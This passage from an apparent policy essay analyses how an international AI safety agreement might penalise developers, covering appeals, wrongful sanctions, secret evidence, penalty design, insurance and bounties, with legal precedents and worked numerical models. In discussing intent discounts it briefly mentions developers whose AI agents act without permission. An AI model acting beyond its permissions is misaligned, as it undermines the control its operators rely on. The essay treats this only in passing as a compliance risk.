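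A lenient board that overturned 60% of all sanctions, deserved or not, would do much more damage. p_c would drop to 0.20 and the floor would rise to 2.56. With the penalty still at 1.46, cheating would be worth 0.438 and honesty 0.245. Developers would gain by joining the agreement and staying honest, but they would gain more by joining and cheating.

The prospect of review may also change how the panel behaves. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions, and that it costs little when they can anticipate appeals and decide cases to avoid them. If this effect lowered the panel's own p_h from 0.06 to 0.05, the ceiling with prompt appeals would rise from 11.67 to 14. But a panel that expects the board to catch its mistakes might take less care.

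The inspectorate may also want the right to appeal decisions that clear a developer, as the World Anti-Doping Agency can in doping cases. If such appeals raised p_c from 0.50 to 0.55 and p_h from 0.06 to 0.065, the workable range would move from 1.02–4.67 to 0.93–4.31. This would help deterrence but discourage joining, and it would leave an acquitted developer uncertain for longer.

### Fees and screening

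A developer deciding whether to appeal ignores the costs that its appeal imposes on the inspectorate and the board. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, illustrates this with a reversal worth $250,000 and an appeal that costs the appellant $40,000 and the other side and the court $30,000 each. The appellant will appeal if the chance of success is above 16%, but the appeal is worth its total cost only if that chance is above 40%. A $60,000 fee would raise the appellant's threshold to 40%.

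A full-cost fee could discourage appeals that an AI safety agreement needs. Shavell points out that an appellant may value a reversal less than society does, since a reversal can clarify the law or improve later decisions. Under such an agreement, a reversal would also reassure other honest developers that membership is safe, but the appellant gets nothing for that reassurance.

Screening appeals can save more than charging a fee for them. Many supreme courts first decide from a short written application whether to hear an appeal. In Shavell's example, this step costs $20,000 and shows whether the appeal has a 10% or a 90% chance of success. If the appellant starts with a 50% chance, the expected net benefit is $25,000 for a full appeal without screening and $42,500 with screening, because the court can reject the weak cases without the expense of a full hearing. Neither option is worthwhile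 if the initial chance is below 23%. Above 69%, it is better to skip screening because the court would probably hear the case anyway.

Shavell would let appellants choose between the two routes, since they know their own chances best. He found no legal system that offers both. He also reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail.

Screening is especially risky for a developer like Larch. When Larch first appealed, its logs were gone and its customer had not yet agreed to help, so its case would have looked weak in a quick review of the documents. An agreement that screens appeals should therefore let a developer apply again when it finds new evidence.

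### Facts, law or procedure

Several international bodies already review sanctions or findings of violation, and they differ most in what they may reconsider. The Court of Arbitration for Sport can examine both the facts and the law of a doping case from the beginning. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could review only the legal reasoning of the panels that first heard a trade dispute. Appeals were even more restricted under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions. A state could appeal against a finding about its emissions target only by arguing that it had been denied due process.

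Larch would have lost its appeal under the WTO or Kyoto rules. The panel applied the right rule and followed the right procedure, but it was wrong about what the chips had been doing. Only a board with the sports court's powers could have accepted the customer's copy of the results and rerun a sample. Many of the likely errors in AI verification are factual, so an appeal limited to law or procedure would leave r_h close to zero for those errors.

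A full rehearing is slower and more expensive, and it gives parties a reason to hold back evidence until the appeal. The sports court's rules deal with this by letting arbitrators exclude evidence that a party could reasonably have produced earlier.

Such rules can also shut out a person with a good explanation. In 2009 the International Skating Union banned the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein for two years because of abnormal blood values, although she had never failed a drug test. The sports court upheld the ban. Doctors later diagnosed an inherited blood disorder that could account for the readings. When Pechstein asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2010, it refused, partly because she could have looked for this evidence sooner. The developer of a lawful AI workload that sets off the alarm every time could face the same problem, since it may take months of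 research to work out why. A deadline for new evidence should therefore run from when the developer could have discovered the cause.

The deadline for lodging an appeal can be much shorter, because a developer can say that it disputes a finding well before it can prove its case. The sports court's default is 21 days, and the Kyoto rules allowed 45.

### Secret evidence

A right to present new evidence is of little use to a developer that doesn't know what it has to rebut. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaida. Member states had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence. At that time he could not petition the committee himself and needed a government to take up his case.

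Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him because the EU had violated his rights to defend himself and to effective judicial review. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair the fault. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept him on its list. In 2010 the EU's General Court annulled that decision too, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the General Court's result. The UN committee had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, after 11 years.

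The 2013 judgment offers a useful rule for intelligence reports. An authority may have good reasons to hide evidence from the accused, but it must be willing to show it to the judges. If it refuses, the judges decide using only the evidence they have. The sanction can stand only if at least one of the stated reasons for it has a solid factual basis. The court found that the EU had supplied no evidence to support any of the allegations against Kadi, though it did not declare him innocent.

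An AI agreement that adopted this rule would lose some genuine cases, because some intelligence agencies would rather drop an accusation than show their sources to an international board. If a tenth of all deserved sanctions depended on such evidence, p_c would fall from 0.50 to 0.45 and the floor would rise from 1.02 to 1.15. That increase is modest in the model, but it would be larger for rules on research, which inspectors can hardly enforce without informants and spies.

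In some national security cases, Britain partly solves the problem of secret evidence by appointing a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, who sees the evidence and argues for the accused. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with the accused after seeing it. In an AI case, the advocate would also need an independent engineer with the same clearance, because the people best able to explain a strange power reading work for the developer and would not be allowed to see the evidence.

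In December 2009 the UN Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for what is now the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and reports to the sanctions committee on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list. The Ombudsperson can see only the secret material that governments choose to share.

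By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions and completed 108 cases, according to United Nations (2024). More than half of the completed cases ended with a name coming off the list. But the work has slowed. In the six months to that date, one person came off the list, one stayed on, and nobody submitted a new petition. In the previous reporting period, the reviews led to no removals or refusals.

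### Who decides the appeal

The Ombudsperson can only make recommendations. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the matter to the Security Council. Recommendations now carry far more weight than they did originally, when a single member could block a removal. But the states that imposed the sanction, or their successors on the committee, still make the final decision. The United Nations report discusses how to make the office more independent.

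Under the Kyoto Protocol, the member states decided appeals. Three-quarters of those voting had to agree before a case went back to the branch of the compliance committee that made the original finding. Only Croatia ever appealed. It disputed a 2009 decision about how to calculate its emissions allowance, and withdrew its appeal in 2011 before the other states ruled. One abandoned case is little evidence of how the system would have worked, but under a similar system, a developer accused by a powerful government would have reason to fear a vote of that government's allies.

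Permanent judges are less exposed to pressure in a single case, but whoever appoints them could still influence them. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein argued that sports federations had too much influence over the choice of arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument by five votes to two, but found that the sports court had wrongly denied her a public hearing.

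A country that can block appointments to a court can disable it, as the United States did at the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three judges to hear a case. Every WTO member had to accept each appointment. The United States refused to accept any new ones, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, too few to hear new appeals.

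The WTO's appeals body has no judges, which removes a safeguard and also lets governments block rulings against them. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal and avoid the ruling indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the European Union in a dispute over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Losing governments have filed more than 20 such appeals. Since 2020 the EU, China and some other members have used a substitute arbitration system among themselves, but it doesn't bind countries that stay out of it.

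An AI agreement should therefore say what happens if its board cannot sit. If sanctions waited for a board that never met, every cheat could escape them by appealing, p_c would fall to zero and no penalty would deter anybody. If sanctions applied in the meantime, the agreement would return to the range without appeals. Honest developers would be worse off than with a working board, but the agreement could survive. A simpler precaution is to let judges stay past the end of their terms until their replacements arrive.

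### Whether the sanction waits

When the board does sit, it is harder to decide whether sanctions should wait for the appeal. Delaying every sanction protects the innocent from losses that no later decision can undo, but it also encourages appeals filed only to gain time. Most doping bans apply during an appeal unless the court orders otherwise. Petitioners to the Ombudsperson stay on the sanctions list while their cases are reviewed.

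Faster appeals reduce the conflict. Suppose a developer's whole loss comes from a six-month ban and is spread evenly over those months. If the board takes four months, as it did for Larch, a developer that wins has already suffered two-thirds of the loss, and the ceiling in the fine model is 5.83. If the board takes one month, the ceiling is 9.33. The sports court sets up a special division at each Olympic Games that tries to decide cases within 24 hours, but doping cases usually depend on a few test results and documents, and reconstructing a large computation will take longer.

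A board can also decide early, before it has heard the whole appeal, whether to suspend the sanction. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the sanction is wrongful, L the loss to an honest developer from serving it during the appeal, and D the harm from leaving a guilty developer free for that time. Suspending the sanction is better on average if

q·L > (1 − q)·D

If q is 30% and L is $100 million, the board should suspend the sanction when D is below about $43 million. A fine will nearly always pass this test, because the developer can pay the money into a blocked account and the delay harms nobody. A ban on further training may fail it if the developer could use the delay to build a dangerous model. The board might then allow only work that inspectors can watch closely, such as running an existing model for customers.

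These early decisions can go wrong in either direction. During the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, arbitrators let the 15-year-old Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva compete despite a failed drug test, because her case was still undecided and a suspension could have done her irreparable harm. In January 2024 the sports court banned her for four years. The American skaters who moved up to first in the team event received their gold medals in August 2024, two and a half years late. Medals can still be reassigned after a late ruling, but a rival that lost its lead to a forbidden AI model might never recover it.

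### Undoing the damage

Returning a fine does not make up for the customers a developer lost before the reversal, but compensation can. In the fine model, full compensation for everything lost before a reversal restores the ceiling to 11.67. The benefit to honest members depends heavily on who pays for it. With half the loss suffered before reversal and a penalty of 1.46, an honest developer would receive about 0.026 on average. If honest members funded this through their own dues, they would pay in as much as they received. The fund would then act as insurance, which might save a small laboratory from bankruptcy but would not raise the average value of membership.

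Money from outside the membership would raise that value, as would a payment from a state that had made a false accusation. The prospect of paying might discourage careless accusations, but it could also discourage well-founded ones, since no accuser can be sure of winning. The agreement could limit the payment to accusations made in bad faith or with obvious carelessness, though China would probably have received nothing under that rule for the search of the Yinhe. Compensation should not come out of the board's budget, because the board would then save money by rejecting appeals.

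A reputation is harder to restore. According to the United Nations report, the UN committee announces the names of people it removes from the list, but the Ombudsperson's office never reveals the names of petitioners who stay on it or withdraw. This confidentiality lets people appeal without drawing further attention to themselves. An AI board could likewise keep unsuccessful appeals confidential, and publish successful ones, with its reasons, as prominently as the inspectorate published the original findings.

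Even a public reversal may not restore what the sanction took away. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on appeals by 39 Russian athletes whom the International Olympic Committee had punished for doping at the 2014 Sochi Games, and cancelled the sanctions on 28 of them for lack of evidence. The committee still refused to invite those of the 28 who wanted to compete at the next Winter Games, and the court upheld the refusal on the day those Games opened. An AI agreement could avoid this by automatically restoring licences and market access to any developer that wins its appeal.

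### Why reversals do not measure errors

The sports court overturned 28 of 39 Sochi sanctions, or 72%, because it found the evidence insufficient. Its secretary general said that the ruling did not declare the 28 athletes innocent, so the result does not establish that 72% of the sanctions were wrongful. The Ombudsperson's record is also hard to read as a count of errors, because the Ombudsperson considers whether there is a basis for sanctions at the time of the review. A person who once belonged to Al-Qaida and has since left can come off the list even if the original listing was correct.

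Reversal rates also depend on who appeals. Suppose that 5 out of 100 sanctions are wrongful and the board again overturns 60% of wrongful sanctions and 10% of correct ones. If only the innocent appeal, the reversal rate is 60%. If everybody appeals, it is 12.5%. If 40 of the 100 sanctions were wrongful but a timid board overturned only 10% of both wrongful and correct ones, the rate would be 10%. A panel judged by its reversal rate would look most reliable in the case where it had imposed the most wrongful sanctions.

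Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives an extreme example of the same problem in trials. Suppose 99% of defendants are liable and settle, while the other 1% have evidence that clears them and go to trial. Defendants then win every trial, although almost all defendants are liable.

Settlements could similarly hide an AI inspectorate's wrongful sanctions. If the penalty is 1.46, the chance of losing an appeal is 40% and legal costs are 0.20, an innocent developer expects to lose 0.784 by appealing. It would accept any penalty below 0.784 in return for not appealing, and its case would never appear among the reversals.

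An inspectorate could estimate its error rate by having outside experts re-examine a random sample of closed cases, including those that nobody appealed. To estimate p_h, it would also need to test the whole procedure on developers known to be honest. For example, it could ask volunteers to run lawful but suspicious-looking workloads under observation and count how many of them a panel would have sanctioned. There are so few frontier AI developers that these estimates would remain rough for years. If experts reviewed 20 sanctions chosen at random and found no mistakes, the true share of wrongful sanctions could still be as high as 14%.

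## How large should penalties be when some of those punished are innocent?

No panel or appeal board will catch every mistake, so whoever sets the penalties has to assume that some honest developers will be punished. The best-known economic argument about fines is nevertheless for very large ones.

### Rare checks and very large fines

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a large fine can make up for a low chance of paying it. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the reasoning. A person who cares only about average outcomes compares the gain from an offence with the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. Because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the state can employ fewer inspectors, raise the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. Taken to its limit, the argument supports a fine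 equal to everything the offender owns, which many economists have called unrealistic.

In the fine model, a cheat with a 50% chance of a 1.46 penalty expects to lose 0.73. It would expect the same loss if inspectors caught only 5% of cheats and the penalty were 14.6.

Wrongful sanctions do not by themselves overturn this argument. If inspectors check a tenth as many developers, p_h also falls from 0.06 to 0.006, and an honest developer's expected loss stays at 0.088. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine is still the largest possible one when courts make mistakes, as long as people care only about average outcomes. But the savings must come from checking fewer developers, not from checking them less carefully. If a cheaper inspectorate skipped its confirmatory tests, so that p_c fell to 0.05 but p_h only to 0.02, the penalty floor would be 15 and the ceiling 14, so no penalty would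 work.

Risk aversion is a stronger objection to Becker's argument. Because courts sometimes err, a large fine exposes even people who obey the rules to a small chance of ruin. These people usually far outnumber offenders, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sparing them this risk can justify a substantially lower fine.

The risk-averse developer described earlier, with other assets worth 2, shows how strong the effect can be. With a penalty of 1.46 and a p_h of 0.06, honest membership is worth the same to it as a certain gain of 0.144. If inspectors do a third fewer checks and the penalty rises by half, to 2.19, the developer's expected loss from wrongful sanctions stays the same. But a sanction would now leave it almost bankrupt, so honest membership is worth only 0.003.

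Rare checks backed by huge fines also suit AI badly because a fine does not undo the release of a dangerous model. More frequent checks give inspectors a better chance of finding a forbidden training run early enough to stop it.

### Panels that hesitate

Becker's argument also treats the penalty and the chance of conviction as separate choices. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that they are linked wherever courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. As the penalty rises, judges and jurors worry more about imposing it on an innocent person, so they want more proof before they convict. Very heavy penalties can therefore encourage crime by making convictions rare.

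A simple rule captures the idea. Suppose that a panel minds a wrongful sanction in proportion to the penalty F, and a missed violation in proportion to the harm h. If q is its estimate of the chance that the developer cheated, it will find a violation only when

q > F / (F + h)

If the panel gives the penalty and the harm equal weight, it needs the probability of a violation to be above 50% before it imposes the penalty. If it gives the penalty four times as much weight as the harm, the threshold rises to 80%.

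How much this matters depends on how far convictions fall. On the accuracy curve used earlier (p_h = p_c⁴), a panel that sanctions 50% of cheats also sanctions about 6% of honest developers. Doubling the penalty from 1.46 to 2.92 weakens deterrence only if the panel becomes so reluctant to convict that it sanctions fewer than about 22% of cheats. Even then, its reluctance would protect honest developers, whose expected loss would have fallen from 0.091 to 0.007 at that point.

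Like Kaplow's model, this rule allows a sanction on very weak evidence when the risk is catastrophic. If the harm counts a thousand times as much as the penalty, the panel will find a violation even when it thinks the chance of one is just above 0.1%.

Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, tested Andreoni's theory on 504 participants in Bonn, in groups of three. The first player could take points from the second, who lost 10 or 20 while the first gained 5. The third player could not see whether this had happened, but saw a coloured ball that indicated the truth with a reliability between 60% and 100%. The third player could then deduct 10 or 20 points from the first without losing any of their own.

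Third players punished 65% of the time when the ball suggested guilt and 18% of the time when it suggested innocence. The reliability of the evidence strongly affected their decisions, but neither the size of the deduction nor the harm to the victim had a significant effect. In one result that fits Andreoni's theory, more takers escaped punishment under the larger deduction when the harm was low, but not when it was high. Baumann and Friehe also describe an experiment by Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel with three sizes of sanction, in which only the largest made people less willing to punish.

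The first players' behaviour is a bigger problem for Becker. On average, third players punished 53% of takers and 22% of those who had taken nothing. Taking therefore raised the expected deduction by about 3 points when the deduction was 10, and by about 6 when it was 20. Since taking earned 5 points, the larger deduction should have made it unprofitable. Yet the larger deduction did not reduce taking, although players who thought punishment more likely took less. The deductions were worth only €4 or €8, and a company facing a fine of billions would presumably consider the amount. Still, the result does not support the idea that harsher penalties can simply replace detection.

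### When punishment destroys value

*Better that ten guilty persons escape* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2013) shows that when punishment is costly, wrongful convictions are worse for society than wrongful acquittals, even without any moral objection to punishing the innocent. Forcing a data centre to sit idle is a costly punishment.

Suppose a slightly stricter standard of proof spares one innocent developer and lets one guilty developer go. By Png's result, the two effects on deterrence cancel out. But the panel now imposes two fewer sanctions. If each sanction is a six-month halt that destroys $100 million of work, the change saves $200 million. The best standard of proof is therefore stricter than the one that minimizes the total number of errors.

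This advantage shrinks when the harm from a violation is very large compared with the cost of punishment. The best standard then falls towards the one that minimizes errors, a p_c of 0.63 on the curve above, but in Rizzolli and Saraceno's model it never falls below that level. If the panel convicted on weaker evidence, it would add wrongful findings faster than correct ones, and deterrence would fall. In Kaplow's model, the best standard keeps falling as the harm grows, because innocent defendants and potential violators are separate groups. A frontier developer is in both groups, since it can break the rules and can also suffer a wrongful finding.

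Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining offenders until they have nothing left to pay, and only then imprisoning them, because prisons are expensive to run and prisoners suffer in them. By the same reasoning, an AI safety agreement should provide for fining a developer before closing its data centre, unless the closure is needed to stop a dangerous run.

### Staying well inside the limit

Honest developers may stay well within a rule's limits to be safe. Craswell and Calfee analysed this kind of over-compliance in 1986. A larger penalty leads developers to leave a wider margin.

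Suppose an agreement limits training compute, and inspectors measure a developer's compute with a standard error of 5% of the limit. The developer gains $1 million from each 1% of the limit it uses, up to 110%, and nothing from compute beyond that. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the developer's best choice of compute depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty | Compute used, as a share of the limit | Chance of a wrongful sanction | Unused compute plus expected penalty |
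|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 95% | 17% | $8 million |
| $100 million | 90% | 2% | $12 million |
| $1 billion | 85% | 0.15% | $16 million |

The largest penalty almost eliminates wrongful sanctions, but it leaves the honest developer worse off because the developer gives up so much lawful training. A regulator that looked only at its sanction records would miss this harm. Whether society also loses depends on whether the limit was set at the right level. Negotiators who expect developers to leave a margin below the limit could set it somewhat higher.

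A developer cannot leave a margin for error with every rule. When the wording is ambiguous, as in the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework, the developer may have to abandon a project to be sure of complying. A larger penalty then leads developers to abandon more projects without making the rule any clearer.

### Punishments that end

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained why a temporary punishment can work better than a permanent one, such as expulsion, when members of an agreement can't observe each other's conduct directly. They studied firms that secretly agree to limit production and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price may mean that somebody cheated or just that customers bought less.

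The firms can sustain their agreement by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a set level, and going back to cooperation after a set time. In the resulting equilibrium, no firm cheats, so a fall in demand triggers every price war, and the firms know this. They have to fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices.

The same logic applies to suspending one member of an AI agreement. Suppose membership is worth 1 a year to a developer, which values each year at 90% of the one before. Each year, an honest member has a 5% chance of being wrongly found to have cheated, and a cheat has a 50% chance of being caught. In either case, the member loses its benefits for a set period.

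| Length of suspension | Value of honest membership | Largest one-year gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.57 | 0.39 |
| 4 years | 8.66 | 1.21 |
| 10 years | 7.73 | 2.04 |
| Permanent | 6.90 | 2.79 |

Without errors, honest membership would be worth 10. If a year of cheating brings an extra gain of 1, the shortest suspension that deters it is four years, and errors then reduce the value of honest membership by 1.34. Permanent expulsion would more than double that loss, to 3.10, and the agreement does not need the extra deterrence. Expulsion would also permanently reduce the agreement's coverage, whereas a suspended developer comes back.

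A shorter suspension won't deter a state that stands to gain unusually much from a violation, and even expulsion won't if the gain exceeds 2.79. The comparison with price wars is also limited, because a cartel can return to high prices after a year of low ones, but states that resumed an AI race for a year might not be able to undo what they had built. A suspension should therefore remove benefits such as market access while keeping the safety rules and inspections in force.

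### If cheating is worth far more

The penalties considered so far could deter cheating because the gain from it was modest. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* raises its illustrative gain, G, from 0.35 to at most 0.525, and concludes that the upper limit on the penalty is not the first thing to constrain the agreement. A secret lead in frontier AI could be worth much more. If G is 3 and nothing else changes, deterrence requires a penalty above 7.05, but honest developers will accept at most 4.67. No penalty meets both conditions unless p_h is below about 4.1%.

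Other changes to the agreement can also restore a workable range.

| Change | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.05 | 4.67 |
| p_h falls from 0.06 to 0.03 | 6.60 | 9.33 |
| p_c rises from 0.50 to 0.75 | 4.49 | 4.67 |
| Coverage rises from 60% to 80% | 7.05 | 7.33 |
| Prompt appeals | 7.28 | 11.67 |
| Appeals after half the loss has occurred | 7.16 | 6.67 |

Halving the rate of wrongful sanctions creates a wide range of workable penalties, while raising the detection rate by half creates a very narrow one. Appeals alone would also create a workable range if they were prompt, but not if they were slow, even though the board makes the same decisions either way.

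### Do catastrophic stakes call for maximal penalties?

In the high-gain example, no penalty makes the developer both join and comply. Threatening the largest penalty available would therefore fail, though it seems natural when a violation could kill millions of people. With a penalty of 4, honest membership is worth 0.04 and cheating 1.38, so the developer joins and cheats. With a penalty of 6, honest membership is worth −0.08 and cheating 0.38, so the agreement attracts only developers that intend to break it. Above 6.76, no developer joins.

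The argument for maximal penalties also mistakenly bases them on the harm to the world instead of the gain to the developer. In Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a disaster costing $10 trillion and a 50% detection rate, that would be $20 trillion, which no developer could pay. The formula is meant to make offenders take account of the harm they do. If the aim is to stop a violation altogether, the penalty only has to exceed the offender's net gain, after allowing for errors, so a more dangerous model needs a larger penalty only if it is also more profitable to build.

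Maximal penalties have a stronger case under domestic law. With the V of 5 used earlier for a large market, the ceiling is 80, so the negotiators have plenty of room above 7.05. They also have reason to leave a margin, because they won't know the true gain from cheating. In the original example, a penalty of 1.46 deters gains up to about 0.54, and one just below the ceiling of 4.67 deters gains up to about 1.95. This uncertainty therefore justifies a penalty near the ceiling, but not one above it, because a treaty or code would then lose its honest members.

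### Graduated penalties

An agreement could begin with a light penalty and impose a heavy one only after a second finding of violation. Economic research on repeat offences only partly supports this. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) considers four sets of assumptions about what offenders gain. Heavier fines for a second offence may be best under one set, and lighter fines under another. Under the other two, the fine should stay the same.

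The risk of wrongful findings is a separate reason to make penalties rise with repeated findings, because two independent mistakes about the same developer are rare. In the original example, an honest developer has a 0.36% chance of two wrongful findings over two years, while a developer that cheats persistently has a 25% chance of two correct ones. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for a first finding and 3.93 for a second. This schedule deters persistent cheating as strongly as a flat penalty of 1.46 per finding, but it cuts an honest developer's expected loss over the two years from 0.175 to 0.072.

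Graduated penalties, however, are weaker at deterring a single violation. A developer that cheats only in the first year adds about 0.31 to its expected penalties, including the higher risk it carries into the second year, and its net gain is 0.45. Graduated penalties therefore suit late declarations and poor record-keeping, where one lapse does little harm, but not a rule against a training run that a developer needs to complete only once.

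When errors repeat, honest developers can also lose more under the graduated scheme than under the flat penalty. For example, if 6% of honest developers run a lawful service that leads to a wrongful finding every year, an honest developer loses 0.266 on average under the graduated scheme. A panel should check whether a second finding has the same cause as the first before treating it as proof that the developer keeps breaking the rules.

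### Harm, intent and size

Penalties can instead rise with the seriousness of the violation. If a small hidden run and an enormous one carry the same penalty, a developer that has already broken the rule has no reason to stop. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell, in *law, public enforcement of* (2008), warn that it can conflict with deterrence overall, because the penalty for the lesser offence may have to be too low to prevent it. The scale need not rise smoothly. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, finds that when false convictions are themselves harmful, the best penalty and the care a court should take sometimes jump at a certain level of harm.

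A penalty can depend on the harm that occurred or on the danger the developer created. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey, a faulty chemical tank has a 10% chance of leaking and causing $10 million of damage. A $10 million fine after a leak and a $1 million fine for using the tank cost the owner the same on average, but the smaller fine is easier to pay and exposes the owner to less risk. If an AI disaster would bankrupt the developer responsible, only a penalty for the dangerous act can work. But inspectors must then judge conduct before anything has gone wrong, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes.

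Lower penalties for unintended breaches would protect developers whose agents act without permission. Suppose an accidental breach carries a quarter of the full penalty, and every honest developer wrongly found in breach gets this discount. If half the cheats can also pass off their violations as accidents, the workable range for the full penalty moves from 1.02–4.67 in the original example to 1.51–18.67. The discount weakens deterrence somewhat, so the full penalty has to be higher, but honest developers will accept the increase because they face only a quarter of it.

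An intent discount helps an innocent developer only if the panel that wrongly finds a violation also accepts that the developer didn't intend one. The panel in Larch's case might well not have accepted that. A panel that wrongly believes a developer carried out a secret training run will probably also believe that the developer meant to hide it. The discount therefore helps developers that broke the rules by accident much more than those punished because of faulty measurements.

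Penalties could also vary with a developer's size. In an earlier example, a small developer would accept a penalty of at most 0.83, but deterring a larger one required 1.02. If the small developer's net gain from cheating is 0.20, a penalty of 0.45 is enough to deter it, so the agreement could set penalties of 0.6 for the small developer and 1.46 for the larger one. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) supports some restraint even when everyone faces the same fine. It finds that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders and may be below that of most offenders.

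Penalties scaled to a company's size deter too little when a small company could gain a lot from a violation. A laboratory with 20 employees might profit as much from a stolen algorithm as a large company would, and a large company might ask a small partner to do the forbidden work. The penalty should therefore depend on the company's revenue, who controls it, and the computing power and expected profit involved.

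### Time to correct a breach

A correction period lets a developer avoid a penalty by fixing the problem within, say, 30 days. For a broken meter or a missing form, this removes nearly all the harm of a harsh finding. But it also lets a developer put off spending on compliance until inspectors find a breach. If power meters cost 0.20 a year, inspectors take six months to notice that they are missing, and the developer then has a month to install them, it saves 0.117 by waiting. A charge equal to that saving would remove the incentive to wait, and a developer whose meters had been in place all along would pay nothing.

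Allowing a correction period without penalty for completed training runs would remove almost all deterrence, because the developer would already have its model and could not reverse what it had learned. The agreement could limit correction periods to breaches that are visible, reversible and brief.

A correction period does little to help a developer that never broke the rule. Larch could not correct a training run that had not happened, and it needed the 30-day period to look for evidence. An agreement should therefore let a developer use the period to contest the finding, and should not treat a correction as a confession.

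### Correcting without punishing

Inspectors can order a developer to isolate a model, accept closer monitoring or delete the results of a forbidden run without calling any of this a punishment. This helps because some corrective steps hurt cheats much more than honest developers. A cheat that must delete its secret model loses everything it gained by cheating, while an honest developer may have no such model.

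In the high-gain example, confiscating the gain from half of the cheats lowers the average gain from 3 to 1.5. The penalty floor then drops from 7.05 to 3.64, below the ceiling of 4.67, which creates a workable range of penalties without any improvement in accuracy. This range disappears if an honest developer loses more than about 0.91 on average from a wrongful order, so wrongful findings must seldom lead to the deletion of valuable lawful models. The calculation also assumes that inspectors act before the cheat has sold access to the model or copied it elsewhere.

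Correction cannot entirely replace punishment. If deletion were the only consequence of being caught, a cheat could lose only what it gained by cheating. With G at 3, cheating would be worth 1.88 on average, compared with 0.28 for honesty. Deletion works best combined with a moderate fine, because deletion removes the gain and the fine makes the attempt unprofitable.

### Insurance and bounties

Honest developers could also insure themselves against wrongful fines. The risk-averse developer above values membership at 0.144 when it bears the risk alone. If it could buy full cover for a premium equal to its average loss, 0.088, it would value membership at 0.192.

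But an insurer would have as much trouble as the panel in telling which fines are wrongful, and if it pays them all, it also protects cheats. Polinsky and Shavell similarly note that drivers' liability insurance weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits. With a penalty of 1.46 and the same premium for everybody, the insurer could cover at most 30% of each fine without the uninsured part falling below the floor of 1.02. Paying only after an appeal board cancels a fine avoids this problem, but leaves out innocent developers that lose their appeals.

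The economist Robin Hanson has proposed enforcing laws through "fine-insured bounties". Everyone who might break a law must hold insurance that pays the fine, and anyone who proves a violation collects a bounty from the fine. The insurer can then charge suspicious clients more or demand to inspect them. Some people have suggested using the scheme to restrict AI development.

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, written by an advocate of bounties, discusses three of their weaknesses. An offender might pay an informant to keep quiet. In the site's example, a laboratory facing a $50 million fine offers $15 million, more than the $10 million bounty. Informants might also make false accusations, and researchers might avoid lawful work for fear of large fines under vague rules. The site argues that paying bounties only after a conviction strongly discourages baseless claims.

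That protection is weaker when panels make mistakes. If a false accusation has a 5% chance of succeeding, a $10 million bounty makes it worth $500,000 on average. An informant who can file one for $50,000 would profit on average, and could also demand money from the innocent laboratory for not filing. A deposit of about $475,000, which the informant loses if the case fails, would make the false accusation unprofitable. A report with a 50% chance of success would still be worth making, although an employee without savings might be unable to pay the deposit.

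How much a fine deters cheating under compulsory insurance depends on how well insurers can identify cheats. If 10% of developers cheat and the insurer cannot tell which ones, everybody pays a premium of about 0.152 in the original example. Honest membership is then worth 0.128 and cheating 0.578, so the fine no longer deters anybody. An insurer that could recognise cheats would charge them enough to restore the deterrent, but frontier AI has too few developers and too little claims history to identify them statistically. The insurer would have to inspect its clients, and they would have to show it the code and records that many hesitate to show an inspectorate.

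## What protection do AI rules give an accused developer?

In the European Union, a single body investigates an AI developer, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the fine, and judges review the decision only afterwards. Under the American state laws on frontier AI, an attorney general has to convince a court before the developer owes anything. The European body can act sooner and impose heavier penalties, so an honest developer there depends more on the protections it has before the decision.

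### How the European Commission builds a case

The EU's AI Act regulates the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, whose powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have a further year, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

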